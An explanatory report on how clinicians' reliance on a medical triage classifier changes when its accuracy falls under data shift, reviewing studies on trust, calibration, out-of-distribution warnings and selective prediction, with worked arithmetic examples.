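The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy throughout each system's life, state that level in the instructions for use, and collect performance data after release. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them according to the instructions and report serious incidents.

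These duties don't apply yet because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk uses, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to run post-market surveillance. The AI Act gives no figure for acceptable accuracy, or for how far accuracy may fall before someone has to act.

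## Predicting how users' reliance changes when accuracy falls

After a classifier's accuracy drops, staff keep using it until the hospital repairs or withdraws it. The harm done in that time depends on whether they follow its advice as readily as before, and on whether the advice they stop following is wrong.

### The arithmetic of a fall in accuracy

For a decision with two possible answers, let p be the classifier's accuracy, A the share of its right advice that the user follows, and R the share of its wrong advice that the user rejects. The earlier formula for a user's final accuracy then becomes

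team accuracy = p·A + (1 − p)·R.

Suppose a nurse follows 95% of the triage classifier's right advice and rejects 30% of its wrong advice. When the classifier is right 90% of the time, her final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 88.5%. If the classifier's accuracy falls to 70% and she keeps following and rejecting its advice at the same rates, her final accuracy falls to 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30, or 75.5%. If she scores 78% alone, using the classifier improved her accuracy before the shift but reduces it afterward.

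Each point of accuracy that the classifier loses costs the team A − R points, which is 0.65 here. The team drops below the nurse's own 78% once the classifier's accuracy drops below about 74%. She should now rely on the classifier less, but how she does so makes a large difference:

| What the nurse does once the classifier is right 70% of the time | A | R | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 95% | 30% | 75.5% |
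| Overrules a random fifth of the advice she used to follow | 76% | 44% | 66.4% |
| Ignores the classifier | 78% | 78% | 78.0% |
| Catches more of its errors and still follows the right advice | 95% | 50% | 81.5% |

The third row assumes she is equally accurate on the patients the classifier gets right and on those it gets wrong. General suspicion is the worst response in the table, because most of the classifier's advice is still right.

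The formula also shows why falling agreement is poor evidence that users have noticed a problem. Even with A and R unchanged, the nurse agrees with 92.5% of the classifier's advice before the shift and 87.5% after it, because more of the advice is now wrong and she sometimes rejects wrong advice. The team's accuracy also goes from 1.5 points below the classifier's to 5.5 points above it without any change in her behavior.

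### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

A nurse rarely knows p, but she has the figure in the developers' documentation and what she has seen on the ward. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how people weigh the two. They asked 1,994 online workers in the US to predict, from real speed-dating records, whether one person would want to see the other again. For each of 40 dates, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their own. Some had read that the model was right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and others had read no figure, but everyone saw the same predictions. After 20 dates, a screen showed participants their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

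Part of the analysis used the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements with the model in which the participant changed to the model's answer. Unlike agreement, it excludes cases where the participant already had the model's answer. Before the feedback screen, participants who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched more often than the others. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4% after it, so the feedback weakened its influence but did not remove it. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, though the researchers caution that much higher stakes might.

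They then varied the accuracy on the feedback screen. The 757 new participants had read a stated accuracy of either 60% or 90%. This figure still affected switching after a screen that showed 100%, but had no significant effect after one that showed 55%. A further experiment with 1,042 people used a wider gap between the stated figures, 50% and 90%. The model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates, then gave everyone identical advice on the other 20. This time the stated figure had an effect even after a 55% screen. People who had seen the model do better also followed it more, whichever figure they had read at the start.

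So people respond to a fall in accuracy if someone shows it to them. On most wards nobody shows staff the fall, and until the labels arrive, the stated accuracy may be the only figure they have. An exploratory analysis suggested that participants also compared the model's score with their own and trusted the model more if its score was higher, unless that score was far below its stated accuracy. Few nurses know their own score, so most could not make that comparison.

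Staff tend to discover false alarms before missed cases, so a shift that adds false alarms is likely to reduce reliance sooner than one that adds missed cases, even if the missed cases are more dangerous.

Users may not consider whether a stated accuracy applies to their own patients. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy and others in which people chose between models that predict reoffending. Participants paid most attention to the size of the training set, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy, and less often considered whether the training data were relevant.

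### Agreement in place of feedback

Without feedback, people can still compare the model's answers with their own. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) suspected that people judge a model by how often it agrees with them when they feel sure. They used a pilot study with 315 people to find speed dates about which most people were confident in their answers, whether right or wrong. In the main experiment, 301 participants worked through 20 of these dates with a model that gave the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them.

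The researchers kept the model's accuracy at 70% in every group by matching each date where it disagreed with a correct majority to one where it disagreed with a mistaken majority. Participants received no feedback on these dates. Everyone then saw identical advice on 10 dates that people found hard.

Participants whose model had always agreed with the majority switched to its answers more often than those whose model had agreed on 40% of the dates. The standardised difference was 0.49, roughly a medium effect. The first group also believed their model was more accurate. Agreement increased reliance on wrong advice as well as right advice, and did not make participants more selective.

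When 466 other participants learned that their model had been right on 50% or 80% of the first 20 dates, that figure affected their reliance, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect overall. Among those who saw 80%, people who had disagreed with the model more often went on to rely on it slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that these participants had begun to doubt their own ability.

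Another experiment without feedback varied how confident people felt when they agreed and disagreed with the model. Confident disagreements reduced people's reliance on the model if they had also felt confident about the cases on which they agreed, but made no significant difference if they had found those cases hard.

These results suggest that users will notice some shifts much sooner than others. If new equipment makes the triage classifier flag patients who are plainly well, nurses will confidently disagree with it and probably rely on it less. If the new errors involve patients whom nurses also find hard to assess, the nurses may not notice them. The problem is worse when users make the same mistakes as the classifier. At the hospital that revised its coding manual, staff who still read the code in its old sense would agree with the classifier's errors and take that agreement as a sign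 of accuracy.

### Two experiments on shifted cases

Yin and Lu changed a model's accuracy by choosing its answers. Two other studies gave people cases from outside a model's training distribution, and their results seem to conflict.

In *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied reliance under covariate shift. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), they found that people relied on the model more for out-of-distribution cases, where it was less accurate. This supports the claim that reliance can rise as accuracy falls, but the 2022 account doesn't give the size of the effect.

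Liu and colleagues used three datasets. Two describe criminal defendants, and the task is to predict whether a defendant will violate the terms of release before trial (the ICPSR data) or reoffend within two years (COMPAS). The third contains short online biographies, and the task is to choose each person's profession from a list of five. They trained linear classifiers only on defendants aged at least 25 (ICPSR) or 26 (COMPAS) and on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies served as the out-of-distribution cases. They chose these splits to make the classifiers' accuracy fall as far as possible.

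For each dataset, they recruited 1,296 online workers and divided them among six conditions, in three of which workers saw the classifier's prediction during the test. Each worker judged 10 in-distribution and 10 out-of-distribution cases.

| | ICPSR | COMPAS | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy, in-distribution | 68.4% | 65.5% | 84.1% |
| Classifier's accuracy, out-of-distribution | 55.0% | 56.1% | 76.6% |
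| Accuracy of people alone, in-distribution | 60.9% | 60.0% | 63.5% |
| Accuracy of people alone, out-of-distribution | 55.9% | 54.5% | 68.4% |
| Agreement out-of-distribution, compared with in-distribution | About 10 points lower | About 10 points lower | Generally higher, by under 4 points |
| Agreement with wrong predictions, out-of-distribution | Lower in all six conditions | Lower in three conditions | No clear change in most conditions |

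On in-distribution cases, participants did worse than the classifier in every condition. On out-of-distribution cases, they roughly matched it in judging defendants but still did worse on biographies, and they did not significantly beat it in any condition. The gap shrank partly because the classifiers became less accurate, as expected from the arithmetic.

At first sight, participants seem to have sensed that the classifiers were less reliable for young defendants, which would contradict Chiang and Yin's result. Their lower agreement with wrong predictions also seems to support this interpretation, since it means they caught more of the errors.

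### Explaining the difference

Liu and colleagues measured agreement, which can change even when reliance doesn't. In the ICPSR data, agreement fell in all six conditions, including the three in which participants could not see the classifier's predictions during the test, so the drop in those three can't have come from relying less on its advice. Lower agreement with wrong predictions also appeared when participants saw no advice. Evidently people's own judgments resembled the classifier's less closely for young defendants than for older ones.

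The lower accuracies explain part of the 10-point fall in agreement. If people's errors had been independent of the classifier's, the ICPSR figures in the table would imply a fall of about 3 points. The rest suggests that people and the classifier tended to make the same mistakes about older defendants and different mistakes about younger ones.

In the COMPAS data, agreement fell significantly in all three conditions without advice but in only one of the three with it. The classifier's advice may have influenced people more strongly out-of-distribution and so hidden some of the fall, which would fit Chiang and Yin's finding. But the evidence is weak, because one result can be significant and another not even when the underlying effects hardly differ.

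The task probably also affects how reliance changes. In pilot interviews with 15 people, participants felt more confident judging professions from biographies than judging defendants from criminal records, because only the biographies seemed to contain enough information. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, found that people's beliefs about how humans and AI compare on a task affect whether they heed advice at all. Once they heed it, they use advice from either source in much the same way. Two groups of users could therefore respond differently to the same loss of accuracy if they began with different views of what the classifier was good at.

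People may also rely more on advice when they know less themselves, which would raise reliance on cases unfamiliar to both the user and the model. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar for the short biographies, which may leave readers unsure. However, people working alone were more accurate on the short biographies than on the long ones. They were less accurate on young defendants, yet agreed with the classifier less. If this explanation is right, reliance must depend on how sure people feel, which can differ from how much they know.

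Whether users could see the shift does not explain why agreement moved in opposite directions. They could see a defendant's age and could tell that a biography was short, but to recognise either as a warning, they would have needed to know which ages or lengths the training data covered.

Liu and colleagues revealed true answers only during a short training phase, so participants could not have learned from the classifier's errors on the out-of-distribution cases. Their lower agreement with the classifier on defendants was therefore not a response to observed accuracy. The speed-dating experiments suggest that regular feedback would have made people rely on the classifier less, but this remains a guess until someone repeats Liu's experiment with feedback.

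More recent work also gives little reason to expect a general rule. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted formulas that combine a human's estimate with a model's, and tested each one on a topic left out of the fitting. On ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, a formula fitted to other topics sometimes did as well as one fitted to the same topic. On questions about prices it did better, perhaps because it was fitted to more data. Where performance differed, the statistical relation between human and model forecasts had sometimes changed a great deal. The paper concludes that this relation varies with the task in ways that are hard to predict.

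A hospital that knows its data have shifted therefore can't predict from that alone whether reliance will rise or fall. It can measure the change by asking nurses, for a small sample of patients, to record their own judgment before they see the classifier's, and by tracking the switch fraction over time.

### Explanations that users can explore

Liu and colleagues tested whether users catch more errors when they can see how the classifier reaches its answers. They compared fixed explanations, which coloured the most important features, with interactive ones, which let participants change a defendant's age or number of prior arrests, or delete words from a biography, and watch whether the prediction changed.

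Interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three datasets, in or out of distribution. They also did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions. In the ICPSR data, that agreement was highest among people who had interactive explanations throughout. Yet more participants found the classifier's assistance useful when the explanations were interactive, at least in the two datasets about defendants. A hospital that judged such a tool by surveying its staff could therefore wrongly conclude that interactive explanations improved accuracy.

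The exit survey gives a possible reason. In the ICPSR data, participants who had explored the explanations were more likely to name age and type of offence as important to their decisions, and less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three most predictive features. In the COMPAS data, they were more likely to name race and sex. The researchers suggest that exploring the model may have reinforced participants' existing biases. However, race does help predict the outcome in COMPAS, so part of that result may reflect what participants learned from the data.

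Some pilot participants also didn't know what to do with the controls. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The researchers added a video demonstration before the main experiment, so the lack of improvement isn't simply due to missing instructions. Still, participants had only five or six training examples with explanations, and someone who used the tool every day might learn more from it.

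### How trust falls and how slowly it returns

A shift can produce a run of bad advice that ends when the hospital repairs the model or the unusual patients stop arriving. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied how such a run affects trust. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer from a simulated AI system and the system's stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the result. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

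On normal questions, the system was right 70% of the time, and its confidence usually indicated whether it was right, ranging from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. One group saw only normal questions. Another saw 10 normal questions, then five wrong answers given with at least 70% confidence, then 45 more normal questions. The group that saw the confident errors bet 5 cents on average, while the other group bet 7 cents. In an analysis that compared participants with their own earlier behaviour, the drop was 1.4 cents.

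A third group instead saw five correct answers given with low confidence. This also reduced their bets, but by less than the confident errors did. After the unusual questions, this group won 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents for the group that saw confident errors and 5.2 cents for people who had seen neither.

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Winnings after the errors (cents) | Average bet, up to question 40 (cents) | Average bet, after question 40 (cents) | Decisions right, up to question 40 | Decisions right, after question 40 |
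|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 188 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 193 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 158 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 147 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 118 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets, but three did. Errors after the fifth hardly lowered bets any further, although they continued to reduce winnings. In the groups that saw five or more errors, people's judgment of when the system was right recovered partly or almost fully, but their bets stayed low.

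This caution cost participants money. Gains and losses were equal, so anyone who expected to be right more than half the time would have won the most, on average, by betting the full 10 cents. Bets may therefore measure nervousness about losing as well as trust. Betting less after the errors was also reasonable, since participants could not know that the system had returned to normal.

The loss of trust spread to questions of a different kind. When confident errors occurred only in mathematics questions or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. If a classifier fails on patients from nursing homes, users may therefore rely on it less for other patients too. Suppose it is still right for 90% of those other patients, but the nurse now follows 85% of its right advice about them, down from 95%, and rejects 35% of its wrong advice, up from 30%.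 Her accuracy on those patients falls from 88.5% to 80%.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also tried to predict each bet. In one of their models, the size of a participant's earlier bets accounted for about 63% of the predictive information, and the system's confidence for 31%. Using the participant's history reduced the average error from 2.9 to 2.0 cents. This suggests that a nurse's record of following and overruling a hospital's classifier may predict her reliance better than anything displayed with the advice.

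The experiment lasted under seven minutes on average, and the researchers note that longer gaps between uses might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust. The experiment also doesn't show how to restore trust. After a repair, it would be reasonable to show staff the classifier's new accuracy on recent local patients, since observed accuracy raised reliance in the speed-dating experiments. Staff could take much longer to notice the improvement on their own.

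### Errors by generative AI and what carries over to classifiers

Generative AI, which produces text, images or diagrams instead of choosing a category, sometimes fails at tasks people find easy while succeeding at ones they find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether failures on easy tasks reduce users' reliance more than failures on hard ones. In the study, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request, followed by a summary of the results. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

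Next, participants bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which earned them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, a participant's best strategy is to bid exactly what they think the chance is worth.

| Failures among the ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance at that success rate |
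|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column gives the value of the chance, which is the success rate multiplied by 50 cents. People bid less after seeing more errors, as expected, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the value of the chance fell by 20. They undervalued the good tool far more than the bad one. The column is a rough standard because people could have bid less partly because they disliked risk, didn't want the effort of writing a request or doubted they could write a good one. Those reasons explain low bids in general better than they explain the weak response to the error rate.

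Average bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams (23 cents) and failures on hard ones (25 cents). The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it is decent evidence against a large effect but can't rule out a small one. Easy failures did lower how useful people said they expected AI to be in a survey, so attitudes and behaviour again gave different results.

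The effect of the number of errors probably applies to classifiers too, because Yin and colleagues also found that people followed a model less after seeing it do worse. The weak response may also apply, but bidding to use a tool differs from deciding whether to follow advice. A nurse receives the alarm whether or not she wants it, and she can rely on her own opinion of the patient instead.

The result about task difficulty is less likely to carry over to classifiers. Anyone can compare a diagram with the request, but a nurse often can't tell at once whether a classifier is wrong. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which people thought a predictive model less accurate if it failed on tasks described as easy. They also point out that the failures in their experiment followed a simple pattern, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Perhaps people don't mind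 strange errors if they can tell when to expect them. The pattern of errors after a distribution shift is seldom so obvious, and users may need help to find it.

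## Giving users confidence scores and warnings that hold under shift

Users who can't see a pattern in a classifier's errors still need to know which predictions to doubt. A hospital can show a confidence score with each prediction, or a warning when a patient's record looks unlike the training data. But developers usually tune both on old data, so a shift that makes the predictions less accurate can also make the scores and warnings less reliable.

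### Confidence scores and calibration error

A neural network first computes one number for each label, called a logit. It then converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and predicts the label with the highest probability. That highest probability is its confidence. If the triage classifier's logits are 2.2 for "has the condition" and 0 for "does not have it", its confidence is e^2.2/(e^2.2 + 1), or 90%.

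Nothing in this calculation ensures that the classifier is right on 90% of the cases to which it gives 90%. Chuan Guo and others showed in 2017 that the large networks of the time tended to be overconfident. To check for this, developers sort labelled cases into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that are right. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

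| Confidence bin | Cases | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75–85% | 300 | 80% | 200 | 66.7% | 13.3 |
| 85–95% | 300 | 90% | 225 | 75.0% | 15.0 |
| 95–100% | 400 | 98% | 350 | 87.5% | 10.5 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b| = 0.3 × 13.3 + 0.3 × 15.0 + 0.4 × 10.5 = 12.7 points.

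The result depends on where the developers draw the bins, and it is unstable when the test set is small. Opposite errors within a bin also cancel out. Suppose half the patients in a bin come from home and half from nursing homes, and the classifier is right for 97% of the home patients and 83% of the nursing home patients. If its average confidence is 90%, the gap is zero.

A score can have a low ECE without being useful. A classifier that is right 78% of the time and shows 78% for every patient has an ECE of zero, but its score can't help a nurse decide whom to check. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It needs no bins, and it penalises a score like this for failing to separate the cases.

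### Temperature scaling and why it can fail

The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before applying softmax. Developers choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the true labels in held-out cases. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

With two labels, T = 2 takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 98% means odds of 49 to 1, which become 7 to 1, or 87.5%. A confidence of 90% becomes 75%, and 80% becomes 66.7%. These are the accuracies in the table, so the correction reduces the ECE to zero. The predicted labels and the accuracy don't change. With two labels, temperature scaling is the recalibration described earlier with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1/T. The slope of 0.71 in one of Kopanitsa's hospital systems therefore corresponds to a temperature of about 1.4.

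Suppose patients at a new hospital get the same scores in the same proportions, but the classifier is right on only 60%, 60% and 70% of the cases in the three bins. The corrected scores are still 66.7%, 75% and 87.5%, so the ECE is 13.5 points, which is worse than the ECE on the old data before the correction. The best temperature would now be about 4.6, but the hospital would need local labels to find it. The old temperature remains right only if cases with a given score have the same error rate in both places.

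In the best-known early test of confidence scores under shift, published in 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and others found that calibration deteriorated as the shift grew, whichever method they used. Temperature scaling worked well on test data similar to the training data, but under strong shift it did worse than ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer methods and real shifts. The researchers trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, including mammograms from different scanners and wildlife photographs from new locations. For single models, the most effective change was adding pictures unrelated to the task to the data used to fit the correction. The researchers added photographs of textures, about one for every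 ten ordinary cases. Temperature scaling with these pictures did at least as well as a method designed for shift.

No label is right for a photograph of a texture, so these pictures probably make the fit less confident in general, which would also explain why they sometimes worsened calibration on familiar data. A hospital that uses them gets underconfident scores on ordinary days but better ones after a shift.

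Starting from a large pretrained model and averaging three models each improved calibration, whichever correction the researchers applied. Under shift, averaged models were best calibrated when the researchers corrected each model before combining them and left out the texture pictures, which often made calibration worse in this setting.

All eight tasks use images. None of these methods would have helped at the hospital that revised its coding manual, because the confidence scores would have stayed the same.

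### Detecting unusual inputs

Out-of-distribution detection scores how much each input differs from the training data. The simplest detector treats low confidence from the classifier as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. A related detector computes the energy of the logits z_i, −log Σ exp(z_i), which is low when at least one logit is high.

Other detectors look inside the network. The Mahalanobis method takes the features f(x) that the network computes for an input and measures their distance from the average features μ_c of each class c,

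d(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where Σ here is the covariance matrix of the features. The matrix makes a deviation count for more if the feature seldom varies in the training data. The Gram method checks whether pairs of features occur together in ways that fall outside the range in the training data.

Developers commonly turn the score into a warning by setting a threshold that 95% of familiar inputs pass, so the detector flags the other 5%. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are unlike the training data and the detector catches 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the other 980, so only 27% of its warnings concern unfamiliar patients.

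Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tried such detectors on three health classifiers, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar inputs:

| Classifier and new data | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, new data | New data flagged (Mahalanobis) | New data flagged (Gram) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions: another collection of skin images | 92.1% | 74.0% | 10% | 26% |
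| Skin lesions: photographs of faces | 92.1% | No correct label | 100% | 95% |
| Lung sounds: recordings from another collection | 78.5% | 2.1% | 46% | 42% |
| Parkinson's disease: healthy people imitating patients | 82.0% | 26.7% | 98% | 99% |
| Parkinson's disease: people walking, jogging or sitting | 82.0% | 45.8% | 100% | 100% |

The detectors almost always flagged a picture of a face, which any user would recognise as the wrong picture, but they missed most of the new skin images, on which accuracy fell by 18 points. Accuracy on lung sounds was 2.1%, so far below guessing that the two collections may have used their labels differently. The energy method, which the researchers used without retraining the networks, usually did much worse than the other two. These detectors date from 2021 or earlier, but newer ones of the same type face a problem that better engineering may not solve.

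### Unusual inputs and likely errors

An input is unusual if p_train(x) is low, but an unusual input doesn't always make an error likely, and an error can be likely on an input that isn't unusual. An error is likely if p_use(h(x)|x), the chance that the predicted label is right where the classifier is used, is low.

The skin images show that a classifier can make errors on inputs that are not unusual. The Mahalanobis detector flagged 10% of the new images, while the classifier was wrong on 26%, so at least 16% of the images were misclassified but not flagged. A detector may also flag an input that the classifier gets right, such as the record of a 101-year-old at the triage desk who is older than anyone in the training data but whose blood results make the diagnosis obvious. In the Parkinson's data, the detectors flagged every recording of everyday movement, and the classifier was right on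 almost half of them. With only two labels, that is no better than guessing, so the warning would still have been sensible.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this mismatch is built into the common methods. Uncertainty-based methods treat ambiguous cases as unfamiliar. Feature-based methods treat distance inside the network as unfamiliarity, although a familiar case may lie far from the average and a new disease may lie close to a known one. The paper also argues that larger models, more data and training on examples of outliers don't remove the problem. The improvement in calibration from texture pictures is therefore not evidence that a similar remedy would fix detection.

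A hospital should test whether a warning predicts the classifier's errors on the hospital's own patients, as well as whether it detects unusual records. If the classifier is wrong about as often on unflagged patients as on flagged ones, the warning gives nurses no reason to treat the two groups differently.

### How users respond to scores and flags

Park and colleagues also converted their detectors' output into a score from 0 to 100 for people without medical training. Inputs that passed the threshold scored 90 to 100, and the rest scored lower. They called this a "confidence score", but it measures how familiar the input is, not how likely the answer is to be right. With the Mahalanobis detector, about 90% of the new skin images would have scored at least 90, though the classifier was right on only 74%.

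In an online study, 192 people looked at simulated results from apps for skin cancer, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease. Each person judged 24 scenarios, half with the score and half without, and said how much they trusted the result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it. The apps' stated accuracy was always 90%.

High scores raised trust and low scores reduced it. The effect size r, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.48 for familiar inputs, which had high scores, and 0.32 for unfamiliar ones. The effect on willingness to decide was weaker (r = 0.18 overall). After seeing the scenarios, participants could also pick out fairly well which new inputs would score high, especially among images.

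This is evidence that people pay attention to such a score, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. Familiar inputs always came with high scores and unfamiliar ones with low scores, so participants may have been reacting partly to the input itself. The researchers suggest assigning scores at random to separate the two effects. This would also test whether people follow a score when it is wrong, which matters most after a shift.

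Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, measured performance as well as attitudes. Their 130 participants supervised a classifier that labelled pictures as cats or dogs. In each of five rounds, participants had 18 seconds to check a grid of 15 pictures and correct the labels. A green border meant the classifier was at least 80% confident, and a yellow one meant it was less confident. Each grid contained five errors, all with yellow borders. One group saw errors on pictures of cats and dogs, which the classifier had learned to recognise, while the other saw errors on pictures of squirrels and other small mammals, which it had not.

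| | Errors on untrained animals | Errors on cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding of how the model works (out of 5) | 3.18 | 2.85 |
| Errors corrected per round (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Time to correct an error | 9.1 seconds | 9.6 seconds |
| Willingness to rely on the model (out of 7) | 3.60 | 3.51 |

The first three differences were statistically significant. Participants who saw flagged squirrels felt they understood the classifier better and worked faster, but they corrected fewer errors. They may have become complacent because the reason for the errors was obvious, though Harris and colleagues warn that such a small difference in performance could be spurious. Both groups saw every error flagged, so the study compares two kinds of error and can't show whether flags help.

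Even with a flag on every error, participants left between 9% and 15% of the errors uncorrected. Some also spent part of their 18 seconds checking all the pictures with green borders, because the classifier's mistakes had made them distrust it. After a real shift, some errors would have green borders, and users who had learned to check only pictures with yellow borders would miss those errors.

### What to tell users when the classifier abstains

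A hospital can also hide doubtful predictions through selective prediction, in which the classifier answers only the cases on which it seems reliable and leaves the rest to a person. Designers often estimate the benefit by combining the classifier's answers with answers that people gave earlier without a classifier. This assumes that people behave the same way after learning that a classifier has abstained.

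Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Their 198 participants each judged whether there was an animal in 80 photographs, all of which the model had deferred to a person. The researchers varied whether participants saw the model's prediction and whether they learned that it had deferred. Accuracy was as follows, with the right-hand column worked out from the published averages:

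| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | About 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | About 59% |

Telling participants about the deferral improved their accuracy, perhaps because they expected a hard photograph and concentrated more, but showing them the model's prediction reduced it. When they saw only the prediction, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on photographs the model had got right and fell by 8.7 points on those it had got wrong. Participants already tended to agree with the model's right answers, so its wrong answers could change more of their judgments.

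Bondi and colleagues chose photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. If the effects of showing correct and incorrect predictions stayed the same, showing the prediction would raise accuracy once the model was right on more than about 63% of deferred cases (8.7/13.8). The researchers doubt that their results will hold for other datasets and users.

A study of clinicians found a side effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination, and the clinicians decided on a treatment for each condition. They treated three patients without AI, then six more with an AI model's predictions. Half the clinicians, roughly, saw every prediction. The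 others saw a message that the model deferred to them wherever its prediction was likely to do harm. For the conditions on which the model was wrong or abstained, the results were:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition whom clinicians treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition whom clinicians did not treat | 31% | 41% | 42% |

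When the predictions were withheld, unnecessary treatment returned to its level without AI, but missed treatment stayed as high as when clinicians saw wrong predictions. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Or the predictions still shown may have drawn their attention to other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

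The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so they hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones. A real detector would leave some wrong predictions visible. The patients assessed without AI also always came first, so tiredness could have affected the comparison, although it would not easily explain why only one kind of error stayed high.

The two studies probably differ because each patient needed three answers, while a wildlife photograph needs only one. When a classifier covers several conditions, a hospital that has to hide one prediction for a patient could hide all of them. That would avoid the misleading contrast, but it would also hide predictions that are probably right. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this.

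### Advising, abstaining and handing over

A hospital can divide the work between a classifier and a person in three ways. The classifier can advise, showing a prediction for every case while a person decides. It can abstain on some cases, so a person still decides every case but sees predictions for only some of them. Or it can hand over some cases to a person and decide the rest alone. Advising lets a person catch any error, but it takes the most time and exposes users to every wrong prediction. Handing over saves the most time, but nobody checks the cases the classifier decides.

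For handing over, the rule that gives the highest accuracy is to defer whenever the person's expected accuracy on the case is higher:

defer x if q_person(x) > q_model(x),

where q is the probability of being right on a case with features x. Suppose the triage classifier is right on 92% of familiar patients and 60% of patients from nursing homes, who make up 20% of the total. A nurse is right on 80% and 75%. The classifier alone is right on 85.6% of patients and the nurse on 79%. If the classifier decides the familiar patients and the nurse decides the others, they are right on 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 75%, or 88.6%.

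This depends on knowing that the classifier is right on only 60% of nursing-home patients. If the old data contained few of these patients and the hospital estimated from it that the classifier was right on 85% of them, the rule would leave them all to the classifier. The hospital would expect 90.6% accuracy overall and get 85.6%. Such estimates are least reliable for the kinds of case that were rare in the old data, which are often the kinds that a shift makes common. Estimates of the nurse's accuracy can also be wrong, because her patients have changed and because she may decide differently when she knows the classifier has deferred.

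In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) propose sending unfamiliar cases to people without first estimating whether a person or the model would do better, because people can often adapt to situations that were absent from the model's training data. They consider choices of action, such as what price to offer a customer, but the reasoning also applies to labels.

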